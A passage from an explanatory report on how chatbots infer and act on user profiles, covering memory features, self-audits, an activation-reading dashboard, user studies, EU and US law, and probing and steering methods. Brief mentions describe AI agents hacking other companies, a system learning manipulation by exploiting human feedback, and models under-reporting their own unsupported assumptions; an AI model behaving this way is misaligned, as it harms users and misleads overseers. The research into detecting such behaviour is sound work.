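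Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT can build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. If the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting a temporary chat, ChatGPT ignores existing memories and creates no new ones. OpenAI makes an exception for limited safety uses in rare, high-risk situations.

ChatGPT's older memory was a list of separate items. The newer version continually updates a broader summary, although some users can switch back. A forum post, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, objects that this takes control away from people who want ChatGPT to keep their exact wording. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, "long-term accuracy" rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. That is a large improvement, but the 2026 figure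 suggests that users still have plenty to correct. A summary that keeps changing also makes it harder to see whether a correction is still there.

### Asking the model what it assumes

The obvious alternative is to ask the model what it has inferred about the user. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tried this with Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. The model refused to state the user's gender in 88% of conversations, typically replying that it would not make assumptions, and refused to state socioeconomic status in 37%. But when they made its reply begin with "I think the gender of this user is", it finished the sentence correctly 86% of the time. The model could therefore usually guess the user's gender even though it usually refused to, but it had not necessarily made that guess before it was asked.

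Newer models differ in how readily they answer. In the informal test involving Aspen and boarding school, Gemini estimated the user's income, while GPT-5.6 declined to.

When a model is asked what it has assumed about a user, its answer isn't necessarily reliable. After 12 models had completed the personal tasks using three facts, Sun and colleagues asked each one to list the claims it had made about the user and mark those based on a stereotype or on no evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12, judged the same responses. In a sample of 400 claims, a human annotator agreed with Opus 95% of the time about whether a claim was unsupported.

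| Model | Unsupported claims, by its own audit | Unsupported claims, by the outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

The model that reported the fewest unsupported claims actually made the most. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between reported and actual unsupported claims was −0.60, but its 95% interval runs from −0.90 to 0.06, so the negative relationship may not be real. The safer conclusion is that developers can't rely on these self-reports to compare models, perhaps because some models label their own guesses more strictly than others.

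A model's audit is more useful for comparing its own responses with each other. When one response had an above-average share of unsupported claims and another had a below-average share, Qwen3.6-plus's audit gave the worse response the higher score about 83% of the time. Qwen3-8B's audit did so only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the better models, a product could use the audit to choose which responses to check again.

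The models were more careful when Sun and colleagues asked them directly what they could infer from the three facts. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of those inferences incorrect. Sun and colleagues contrast this with the personal tasks, where roughly 42% of claims were unsupported, but the two figures may not measure the same thing because an unsupported claim can be true. Still, a user who asks "What do you infer about me?" may get a cautious list, then ask for a dating profile and get one that assumes far more.

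### A dashboard for the user model

Chen and colleagues built a prototype that reads a language model's profile of the user from its activations and lets the user change that profile. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 write 13,900 conversations with users of a specified age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained probes to tell the categories apart.

| Attribute | Categories | Accuracy of the reading | Edits that shifted answers as intended |
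|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | Male, female | 94% | 93% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college or beyond | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 97% | 97% |

To take a reading, the researchers added the sentence "I think the gender of this user is" (or age, and so on) after the user's last message and applied the probe to the end of it. For edits, they trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's own message, without the added sentence. They then changed the activations in ten of the model's layers while it wrote its answer:

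x′ = x + Nv

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, v is the direction that the second probe learned, and N is the strength of the push, set at 8. To test the edits, they asked 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated answers under opposite settings. GPT-4 then tried to match each answer to its setting, where guessing would be right half the time.

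The directions that were best for reading the profile worked less well for editing it, with success rates of 80% to 93%. The percentage on the dashboard and the button beside it therefore use different directions, so a user who changes one doesn't directly change the other. It is disputed whether such probes show that a model represents its user at all.

The dashboard, called TalkTuner, sits to the left of an ordinary chat window. All four attributes start as "unknown". As the conversation goes on, the dashboard shows the most likely category for each attribute, with a confidence percentage. The user can pin a category at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

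Some edits changed the model's factual claims as well as its suggestions. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the model first offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

### What 19 people did with the dashboard

Chen and colleagues asked 11 women and 8 men to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each participant did one task with a plain chatbot, one with the dashboard visible and one with the controls as well, thinking aloud throughout. Their desire to see the user model averaged 6.11 out of 7, and their desire to use the controls averaged 6.00. Most were students or researchers, and nine had doctorates, so their enthusiasm for a dashboard of probabilities may not be typical.

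After six exchanges, the readings of age, gender and education matched what participants had reported about themselves 78% of the time. Across all exchanges, accuracy was higher for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). There were so few participants that a handful of conversations could account for much of this gap.

The dashboard's reading of a user could be wrong and still help explain the model's answers. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female. A dashboard that showed his true gender would have hidden the reason for those suggestions.

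Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low and got an eight-day trip. Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. These were single comparisons in which the setting strongly steered the model and overrode its own guess about the user, so they don't show how often the model gives poor or female users worse answers without that steering. But they gave the researchers something to test, since the team had not expected a bias like the shortened trip.

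Seeing the profile could raise or lower users' trust in the chatbot. Ten participants linked their trust to how accurately the chatbot profiled them, but uncovering stereotypes often reduced trust. Five found it uncomfortable to see what the model inferred about them. One woman, who had received better answers as a "male" user, said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match her profile.

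### Reactions to inferences from real chats

Monteiro and colleagues showed people much more personal material than the four broad categories Chen's participants saw. Their software read each participant's exported ChatGPT history, drew inferences from it and linked every inference to the messages behind it. Most participants rated twelve inferences, six that they had picked themselves and six that the software had selected as especially sensitive.

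Despite this selection, the average comfort rating was 3.97 out of 5. Participants also rated their feelings afterwards, averaging 4.33 for "interested" and 1.67 for "upset". Yet 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Inaccurate inferences caused a disproportionate share of the discomfort. Participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate. They were uncomfortable with 15 of the accurate inferences, or about 9%, and with 22 of the inaccurate ones, or roughly two-thirds. In one case, the software treated a detail from a job advertisement the user had pasted in as a fact about the user. In another, it inferred a habit from a single request.

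People were also less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they found them surprising, giving an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 when they didn't. Permanently displaying the profile might therefore make people more comfortable over time, although the first look could be a shock.

Average comfort was 3.75 when ChatGPT's provider used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside tools acted on it. Each question paired a recipient with a purpose, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people minded the recipient or the purpose. People wanted to correct inferences that were wrong, restrict accurate ones that were private, and let others expire. A user might be happy for advertisers to know about her interest in hiking but not about her marriage, but ChatGPT only lets her keep all of its memory out of advertising or none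 of it.

As with the sick-leave email, a separate research program drew these inferences, so they may not match ChatGPT's own user model. The participants were also unusually familiar with AI.

### What a correction changes

A typed correction is one more piece of text, so it works only if the model gives it more weight than all the cues that led to the mistake. In a small memory experiment by Sun and colleagues, models could remove an entry if a new message directly contradicted it, but the researchers found no case of a model removing one for that reason. GPT-5.5 kept the entry "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

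Explicitly telling the model "That's wrong" should correct a profile better than telling it a story about a trip. But in some models, stereotypes persist even after users state who they are. Corrections can also fade. Three participants in the dashboard study noticed that the model seemed to lose information they had given at the start.

Pinning an attribute avoids the fading because the software reapplies the edit whenever the model writes. It also keeps the correction out of the chat history. However, Chen and colleagues assumed that the four attributes were independent, and editing one can change others. Holmov and colleagues found that their edits changed answers about attributes they had not targeted. A user who corrects her income could unknowingly lower the model's estimate of her education.

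Even a perfect correction doesn't stop unequal treatment. If a model gives women vaguer travel advice, a woman whose profile wrongly lists her as a man will get vaguer advice once she corrects it, so she would be better off leaving the mistake alone.

### Does a warning weaken persuasion?

A product could also warn users that it is tailoring a message to them, without showing the profile. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested this with British political advertisements from Facebook that a language model had scored for their appeal to people high or low in openness to experience, a personality trait. Participants were in the top or bottom 30% on that trait. Each saw five advertisements that didn't suit their personality and ten that did, five of which came with a popup. In the later versions,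 the popup began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you."

| Average persuasiveness, out of 5 | Not targeted | Targeted with warning | Targeted without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (666 people) | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Study 2a (432 people) | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| Study 2b (669 people) | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

The warning left most of the advantage from targeting in place, but Carrella and colleagues' conclusion that it had no meaningful effect is a little too strong. On a simple average of the three studies, the warning removed just under a quarter of the advantage, and in the last study the reduction was narrowly significant. The researchers' threshold for a negligible effect was 0.126 points, about 70% of the average targeting advantage.

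Participants may have taken the popup as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. They also knew that the personality information came from surveys they had filled in. Carrella and colleagues note that people object more when a platform has inferred such information, so a warning about a chatbot's silent inference might work better. It might also work worse, because a conversation offers many more chances to persuade than an advertisement does. Participants rated how persuasive the advertisements were, which is different from being persuaded.

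Showing people their profile may help them more than a general warning. In an earlier study that Carrella and colleagues describe, people who first learned about their personality became better at spotting advertisements aimed at it. That study didn't measure whether the advertisements persuaded them less.

### Objections to showing the profile

Showing users their inferred profile can make a stereotype feel official. One participant in the dashboard study imagined a man whose friends tease him for seeming feminine and whose chatbot then labels him female. Another noted that a poor user might have to click on "low" to correct the profile. The categories can also exclude people. Chen and colleagues dropped a non-binary option because the artificial conversations and the resulting probes conflated gender identity with sexual orientation.

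The best reply is that hiding the label wouldn't stop the model from suggesting dresses. A product could also show the assumption without labeling the user, for instance by adding "I've listed budget hotels. Should I include more expensive ones?" This lets the user correct the suggestion without stating her income, but only if the developer or the model can detect that the assumption affected the answer.

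Another objection is that displaying a profile creates new data. Monteiro's software turned remarks scattered over months into a list of explicit claims, which an advertiser or a thief could use far more easily than the original chats. When a user corrects the profile, the company also gets a confirmed fact in place of a guess. Seven participants in the dashboard study worried about privacy, and three of them mentioned targeted advertising.

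A dashboard doesn't have to save its readings, though, and its controls could spare users from typing personal details into the chat. Users would still have to trust the company to discard the readings. Showing users nothing doesn't reassure them either. In *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about what AI models infer from images and videos. One participant suspected that a model had read their photo album after it named the place where they had taken a picture.

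Controls can also shift responsibility from the company to the user. In the memory experiment, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 125 inferred attributes after eight rounds of conversation. At ten seconds each, checking them would take about 20 minutes. The people with the most to lose, such as children or users who depend on the chatbot, may be the least likely to check. A user who sees only her own profile also can't tell whether people with different profiles get better answers.

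Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that constant requests for permission could overwhelm users. Stricter defaults would help, such as keeping inferences about relationships private unless the user decides otherwise. Sun and colleagues propose labelling each stored item as something the user stated, something the model inferred from evidence, or something the model generated without evidence. The company could then delete unsupported items itself and ask the user only about inferences that have some evidence.

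## What the law says about inferred profiles

Some laws already give people rights over what a company concludes about them, but legislators mostly had written records in mind. Suppose a borrower who is behind on two credit cards uses a lender's chatbot, which infers that she is short of money and words its loan offer accordingly. The lender deletes the chat when it ends, and nobody records the inference in a file.

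A right to see one's data is of little use once the data no longer exist. Bans on manipulation and discrimination are more useful then, because they cover how the chatbot treated a user, though she may struggle to prove what happened.

### Whether an unwritten guess is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that this can include opinions and assessments. If the lender saved "short of money" beside the customer's name, the note would almost certainly be personal data, even if it was wrong.

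Her messages are personal data too, so the lender needs a legal basis for processing them whatever the chatbot infers. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as her economic situation. The definition doesn't mention storage, so the chatbot is arguably profiling her while it writes the offer.

It is an open question whether an inference is personal data while it exists only in a model's activations. One view is that it is information about the customer in an unusual format, like an encrypted file. The opposing view is that nobody at the lender can read it without a probe or a decoder. On that view, if every decodable trace of a writer counted, a spam filter would hold personal data about the religion of everyone who sent an email. The first view seems stronger when the inference changed the lender's offer, because the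 lender's system has then used it.

The EDPB (2024), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, said in its opinion on AI models that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could obtain personal data about the people in its training set, either by extracting the data directly or through queries. This test concerns training data, but a model infers a user's profile anew from each conversation, so a lender could use an anonymous model and still profile its customers.

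### Sensitive facts revealed indirectly

The GDPR gives extra protection to data revealing characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. The GDPR's full list, quoted in Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, does not include debt.

In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. As Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains, the Court held that data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information get the same protection as openly sensitive data. Under a later ruling, according to Mondaq's *May you inadvertently be processing special category data*, orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even if the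 conclusion about the buyer is wrong or the seller never meant to collect health data.

If the customer adds that she is losing sleep over her debts, that remark could therefore be health data, although the debts themselves are not. Taken literally, the rulings would make most long conversations sensitive data, since language models can infer so much from ordinary text. British guidance is narrower and depends on whether the company intends to make the inference or to treat people differently because of it. There is still dispute over how far the EU rulings extend to inferences that a chatbot could make but nobody asked for.

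### Seeing, correcting and objecting

If the customer asks the lender for a copy of her data the next day, the lender has nothing to give her. The GDPR's preamble says that companies shouldn't keep data merely to answer possible requests. The right to correct inaccurate data doesn't help her either, because the lender has no data to correct.

The right to object is more useful because it applies to future processing. She can object to profiling that the lender justifies by its "legitimate interests", and the lender must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the profiling is for direct marketing, the lender must stop without exception. Lawyers could argue about whether an offer in a chat she started is direct marketing. Stopping is also hard in practice. The lender can instruct the chatbot to ignore signs of money trouble, but the experiments on film recommendations suggest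 that neither instructions nor edits to activations reliably remove an attribute's influence.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. In case C-634/21 (2023), on credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By analogy, inferring that a customer has money trouble might count if the inference largely determined which loans the customer could get. Friendlier or more urgent wording probably isn't a significant enough effect by itself.

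Where these rules do apply, the company has to explain its decision. Case C-203/22 (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. It suggested that the company might explain how far changes to her data would have altered the result. A lender could produce something similar with a matched-pair test, which would be better evidence than the chatbot's account of its assumptions.

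These rules may change. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on a reform of the GDPR, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted one. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, relying on the privacy group noyb, reports that companies would generally be presumed to have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI, though users would keep the right to object. The article also says the Council's text narrows the definition of personal data, whereas Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says it keeps the definition and clarifies when pseudonymised data fall within it.

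### A proposed right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that people have too little control over what companies infer from their data. They propose a right covering high-risk inferences, which threaten someone's privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify but are used to make important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

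The question about relevance would separate two uses of a guess that a customer has money trouble. The guess is relevant to which loan suits her, but the lender would find it hard to justify using it to decide when to pressure her.

One philosophical challenge to the proposal is the "Inference Principle" discussed in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, which holds that someone who obtains information legitimately can draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. The customer told the chatbot about her credit cards herself, so drawing inferences from what she said would not violate her right to privacy. Even if that is correct, it addresses only part of the proposal, which also covers whether an inference is reliable and what a company does with it.

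A practical objection is more serious for chatbots, because a language model may draw thousands of inferences that nobody planned, while a credit agency can list the ones it draws. To show that the model's inferences are reliable, the lender would have to decode them and compare them with the truth, which would create a record the customer might not want. The proposal would work better if the lender justified each *use* of an inference, such as using signs of debt to put the cheapest loans first.

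### Manipulation under the AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain practices that manipulate or deceive people (Article 5(1)(a)) or exploit their vulnerabilities (Article 5(1)(b)). Both bans can apply without a stored profile. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret them element by element, but the guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the articles mean.

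Point (a) applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. One of the Commission's examples is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data. The Commission says that a technique can be purposefully manipulative even if no person planned it. A system can learn such techniques from its training text or by exploiting human feedback, as the simulated therapist did. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" doesn't count if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The guidelines don't clearly distinguish a learned technique from an incidental one, and a company accused of manipulation would probably dispute which one its system used.

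Point (b) requires no special technique, but the system must exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission accepts that over-indebtedness can qualify even when it is temporary. Whether two late card payments amount to over-indebtedness is arguable. Loneliness doesn't qualify, because anyone can be lonely, although (a) may still protect lonely people. Accidental bias against poor people isn't automatically exploitation, but it can become exploitation if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause them significant harm, and does nothing.

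Article 5(1)(a) and (b) also both require a material distortion of behaviour. Under (a), the technique must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she does something she otherwise wouldn't have done. Point (b) doesn't require this impairment, since the people it protects may already find it harder to decide freely. An authority needn't wait for the distortion to happen if it is reasonably likely. The authority would normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group. Where manipulation is personalised, it may consider the effect on a particular individual, so a small average effect wouldn't rule out a breach.

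Finally, the distortion must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Commission considers how severe, lasting and widespread the harm is, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Its guidelines treat advertising predatory financial products to people in severe financial difficulty as exploitation. They exempt lawful banking services that use a client's economic situation to support that client. An ordinary loan that costs $1,230 more than a shorter one falls between these examples.

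The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. A hidden system that infers consumers' emotions in order to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy counts as manipulation. The Act uses the term "emotion recognition" only for systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, but the same reasoning about manipulation would apply to worry inferred from text.

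Breaking either ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, which is hard to reconcile with its broad reading of "purposefully". Anyone affected can complain to a national authority. According to IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels*, authorities gained the power to enforce the bans on 2 August 2026.

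The EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other companies. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls this the first test of enforcement, but the case isn't about manipulation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Nobody has yet shown in a public case how an authority would prove that a chatbot exploited something it had inferred.

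Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the Act's transparency rules now require chatbots to identify themselves as automated systems. This tells a customer that she is talking to a machine, but not what the system has inferred about her.

### European rules on advertising and selling

The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses the GDPR's sensitive categories of data. It also bans them from showing profiling-based ads to users they know to be minors. The first ban would not cover an ad based on debt alone.

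It is also unclear whether these bans cover chatbots. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' information and spreads it to the public, whereas a chatbot's answer normally goes to one person. A chatbot with web search might count as a search engine, but the two bans apply to platforms. The bans apply more easily to a chatbot built into a social network. Help Net Security reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over its chatbot Grok, although that case concerns sexually explicit images.

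Consumer law may help the customer more than either the AI Act or the Digital Services Act. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive selling and, as the Commission notes, has no threshold of significant harm. A practice need only be likely to make an average consumer take a decision she wouldn't otherwise have taken. One factor in judging whether selling is aggressive is whether the trader exploits a misfortune "of which the trader is aware". The lender could argue that it wasn't aware of the customer's money trouble because no employee saw the chat. Whether that argument would succeed remains open, but courts have good reason to treat what the chatbot used as something the lender knew. Otherwise, companies could avoid responsibility by using software to detect customers' misfortunes.

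### California and the FTC

California's privacy law explicitly counts inferences as personal information if a company draws them to create a profile. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, the state attorney general's official reading of the law, Bonta and Lee (2022) conclude that consumers have a right to know the inferences a business "holds" about them, including those it generated itself. Under the test described in WilmerHale's *California Office of the Attorney General Clarifies What Constitutes an Inference* (2022), the inference must come from personal information, and the business must use it to create a profile of the consumer.

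A saved note would clearly meet both conditions. The lender could say that it held nothing after the chat and that adjusting one offer doesn't create a profile. A California amendment that took effect in 2025 weakened the argument about format by counting AI systems that can output personal information among the forms such information can take. But a consumer still can't use the right to know to recover what the lender has deleted.

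The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, whether or not a company stores anything. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A lender that tailored its offers after promising not to would be a straightforward case. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A small loss can count as substantial injury if many people suffer it. If a lender's chatbot hurried a borrower into a loan, the lender could argue that she was free to compare other loans. The FTC could respond that she couldn't know why the chatbot was hurrying her.

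### Discrimination in credit, housing and work

American discrimination law protects particular groups, but not people who are short of money. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion, national origin, marital status or age, or because someone's income comes from public assistance. The Fair Housing Act and Title VII, which covers employment, protect some of the same groups. EU directives ban racial and sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services, but don't treat poverty as a separate ground.

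The lender may therefore adapt an offer to a customer's money trouble, but not to her race. If the chatbot inferred from her dialect that she was Black and gave her a worse offer for that reason, the lack of a written record of her race wouldn't excuse the lender.

The law is less settled when a neutral cue produces the difference, for example when mentioning a job hunt lowers the salary recommended to younger users. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an unjustified difference between groups can be illegal even if nobody intended it. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted it for housing in 2015. Whether it applies to credit is disputed, and in 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

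These laws also apply only to certain companies, such as lenders and employers. They would cover a lender's own chatbot, but a company whose general assistant suggests a lower salary to a woman isn't her employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in 2024 let a job applicant pursue a claim that a company selling hiring software had acted as an agent of the employers using it. That reasoning could apply to a chatbot that screens applicants, but it is much harder to apply to one that only gives career advice.

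### Two ways to word the offer

The lender could use the same inference to support the customer, by listing the loans by total cost and explaining the order. It could also use the inference to pressure her, by waiting until she mentions losing sleep, then pushing the five-year loan without stating its total cost and urging her to apply that night.

| Law | Supportive offer | Pressuring offer | How settled |
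|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR right of access | Nothing left to see | Nothing left to see | Largely settled |
| GDPR right to object | Can stop future tailoring | Can stop future tailoring | Argued if the lender denies that it is marketing |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Lawful | Banned if significant harm is likely | Argued |
| EU consumer law | Lawful | Probably unlawful | Argued as to what the lender "knew" |
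| FTC Act | Lawful | Possibly deceptive or unfair | Argued |
| US credit discrimination law | Lawful | Lawful if it depends only on money trouble | Largely settled |

For the pressuring offer, the missing record mostly affects the evidence. A screenshot would show that the chatbot told the customer to apply tonight, but not whether it would have told a calmer or richer customer the same thing. The lender's instructions to the chatbot, its training records and its sales figures could help an authority find out. If these contain nothing about worried customers, the authority would have to test the chatbot itself, and by then the lender may have replaced the model.

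## Reading user models from a model's activations

An authority investigating the lender could demand the weights of its chatbot and search the activations for what the chatbot had inferred about a borrower, but interpreting a reading is harder than getting one. If a probe labels a borrower with a high income "low income", the probe may have failed, or it may have correctly detected the model's mistake. Her bank statements can't settle which happened, because they show only her income and not how the model represents it.

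### Checking a reading against the model's answers

Choi and colleagues check a reading against the model's revealed belief, the user attribute its answers presuppose. They take a conversation x and add requests whose answers depend on the attribute. For nationality, they ask where to renew a driver's license, and an answer naming an office in Tokyo presupposes a user in Japan. A second language model judges what each answer presupposes, and the researchers combine these judgements into the revealed belief R(x).

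Let h be the model's activations and Â(h) the attribute that an instrument reads from them. Steering changes the activations from h to h′ so that the instrument reads a new value, a′. Choi and colleagues then use three measures:

- Consistency: how often Â(h) = R(x)
- Control: how often R(x; h → h′) = a′
- Alignment: how often R(x; h → h′) = Â(h′)

An instrument is consistent if it predicts what the model's answers will presuppose. It could do this by detecting something that merely accompanies the model's belief about the user, so the control measure tests whether changing the reading also changes the answers. Alignment tests whether the reading and the answers change together, including when steering only partly works. Choi and colleagues don't claim that an instrument that does well on all three measures has found the model's "true" representation of the user, and they doubt that such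 a representation is always well defined.

Revealed beliefs are the weak point of this method, because a request meant to reveal a belief can create it. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1 models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. For real conversations, they found only two requests that worked well enough, one for a Wikipedia-style biography box and one for an obituary. Both worked only for gender, and only in the 8-billion-parameter model. To study income, an auditor would first have to find requests that reveal what income the model presumes without influencing that presumption.

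### How the decoder learns to answer questions

To train their decoder, Choi and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts covering 80 attributes. In one pair, the system prompt says that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. They kept a pair only if the model's answers presupposed the intended value of the attribute more strongly than when the system prompt was empty. About 79,000 of 399,000 pairs passed for the 8B model, and 110,000 of 422,000 for the 70B model. Some of the rejected questions were probably poor, but the low pass rates also suggest that an attribute often has no visible effect on a model's answers, even when the prompt states it.

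The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers insert the model's activations in place of a row of dummy tokens, add a question such as "How often does the user exercise?", and train the decoder to answer it. They take activations only from the user's question about calories, so the decoder can't read the system prompt's words about exercise directly and has to use the information the model carried forward from them.

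An auditor needs a separate probe for each attribute, but can ask a decoder about attributes that nobody anticipated. To test this, the researchers left six attributes, including gender and marital status, out of the decoder's training. On most tests, using the decoder worked at least as well for unfamiliar attributes as asking the model an open question. The decoder did worse on country, occupation and religion in a set of invented self-descriptions.

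### Results on real conversations

On the PRISM conversations, the 8B model's decoder matched the user's true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief of the user's gender 73% of the time, outperforming a probe trained on users' true genders. The match with the model's belief matters more to an auditor than the match with the user's true gender.

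The 73% accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how varied the model's beliefs are. If, hypothetically, the model assumed the user was a man in 70% of conversations, always answering "male" would be right 70% of the time. The decoder was also wrong in more than a quarter of conversations, so its reading of one borrower's chat would be poor evidence about her case.

For the 70B model, the decoder matched users' true gender 47% of the time. Asking the model an open question gave the right answer 26% of the time, and a multiple-choice question 6%. The researchers had no revealed beliefs to compare with here. Guessing "male" or "female" at random would be right for about half of all men and women, so these figures are better evidence that asking works poorly than that the decoder works well. The 6% score is far below what guessing would achieve, perhaps because the model usually chose "non-binary"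 as a noncommittal answer. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, though two models from one family can't establish a trend.

### A reading can change while the answers stay the same

To test control, the researchers adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a different answer, for example Lebanon instead of Switzerland, and then let the model continue from the altered activations. They compared two decoder designs, one that reads every layer and one that reads only a middle layer.

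Both designs read users about equally well. Steering through the middle-layer decoder mainly changed the decoder's own output, while steering through the all-layer decoder usually changed the model's answers too. The researchers also trained decoders on the more general data that Pan and colleagues had used for LatentQA. These decoders read the invented self-descriptions almost perfectly but were significantly worse at steering.

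A likely explanation is that activations contain several traces of an attribute and the model uses only some of them. The adjustment can then change traces that the decoder uses but the model doesn't. However, the attribute may still matter when a control test fails, because if the edit changes only one layer, the model can still draw on the unedited layers before it.

### Learning to read and write at once

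Holmov and colleagues designed a method, belief self-distillation, that trains one representation for both reading and steering. They first give a model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether her income is low, middle or high. They record its probabilities, b. Then they use two frozen copies of the model. The first copy processes the conversation, while the second gets only the question about the user. Just 128 numbers pass between them:

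v = A·h₁

h₂′ = h₂ + B·v

Here h₁ is the first copy's activations at the last token of the conversation. The read map A compresses them into v, the 128 numbers. The write map B turns v back into a full-sized list and adds it to the second copy's activations, h₂. Training adjusts only A and B, to minimise the average over conversations and attributes of

Σₖ bₖ log(bₖ / b̂ₖ)

where k runs over the possible answers and b̂ is the second copy's probabilities. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the original probabilities were 70% low, 20% middle and 10% high, and the second copy gave 40%, 40% and 20%, it would be about 0.18. The second copy never sees the conversation, so anything it gets right about that particular user must have come through v.

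The compression loses little of what a probe can read. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes on the 128 numbers agreed with the model's own multiple-choice answers 77% of the time, compared with 80% for probes on all 4,096. The compression does improve steering. The table shows the share of multiple-choice answers about the user that each steering method changed as intended.

| Model | Push through the learned maps | Push on raw activations | Random push |
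|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Llama gave by far the best result. To check that the write map B mattered, Holmov and colleagues replaced it with a random map and kept everything else the same. The learned map did better for 85 of 86 pairs of attribute values in Llama, 62 in Qwen3 and 71 in OLMo.

There are three reasons to discount the 78%. The learned push also changed an average of 37% of answers about attributes it wasn't targeting. The method was trained to reproduce answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and the test used the same kind of question. The researchers also chose the best strength from a range that went up to 1.9 times the average size of Llama's activations, and accepted it as long as no more than 15% of answers broke down.

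For open-ended answers, such as stories and film recommendations, Holmov and colleagues give individual examples instead of rates. They also report that whether a model refuses a request depends partly on the intent it infers. This finding fits earlier work on "user personas" by Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024).

### The default user

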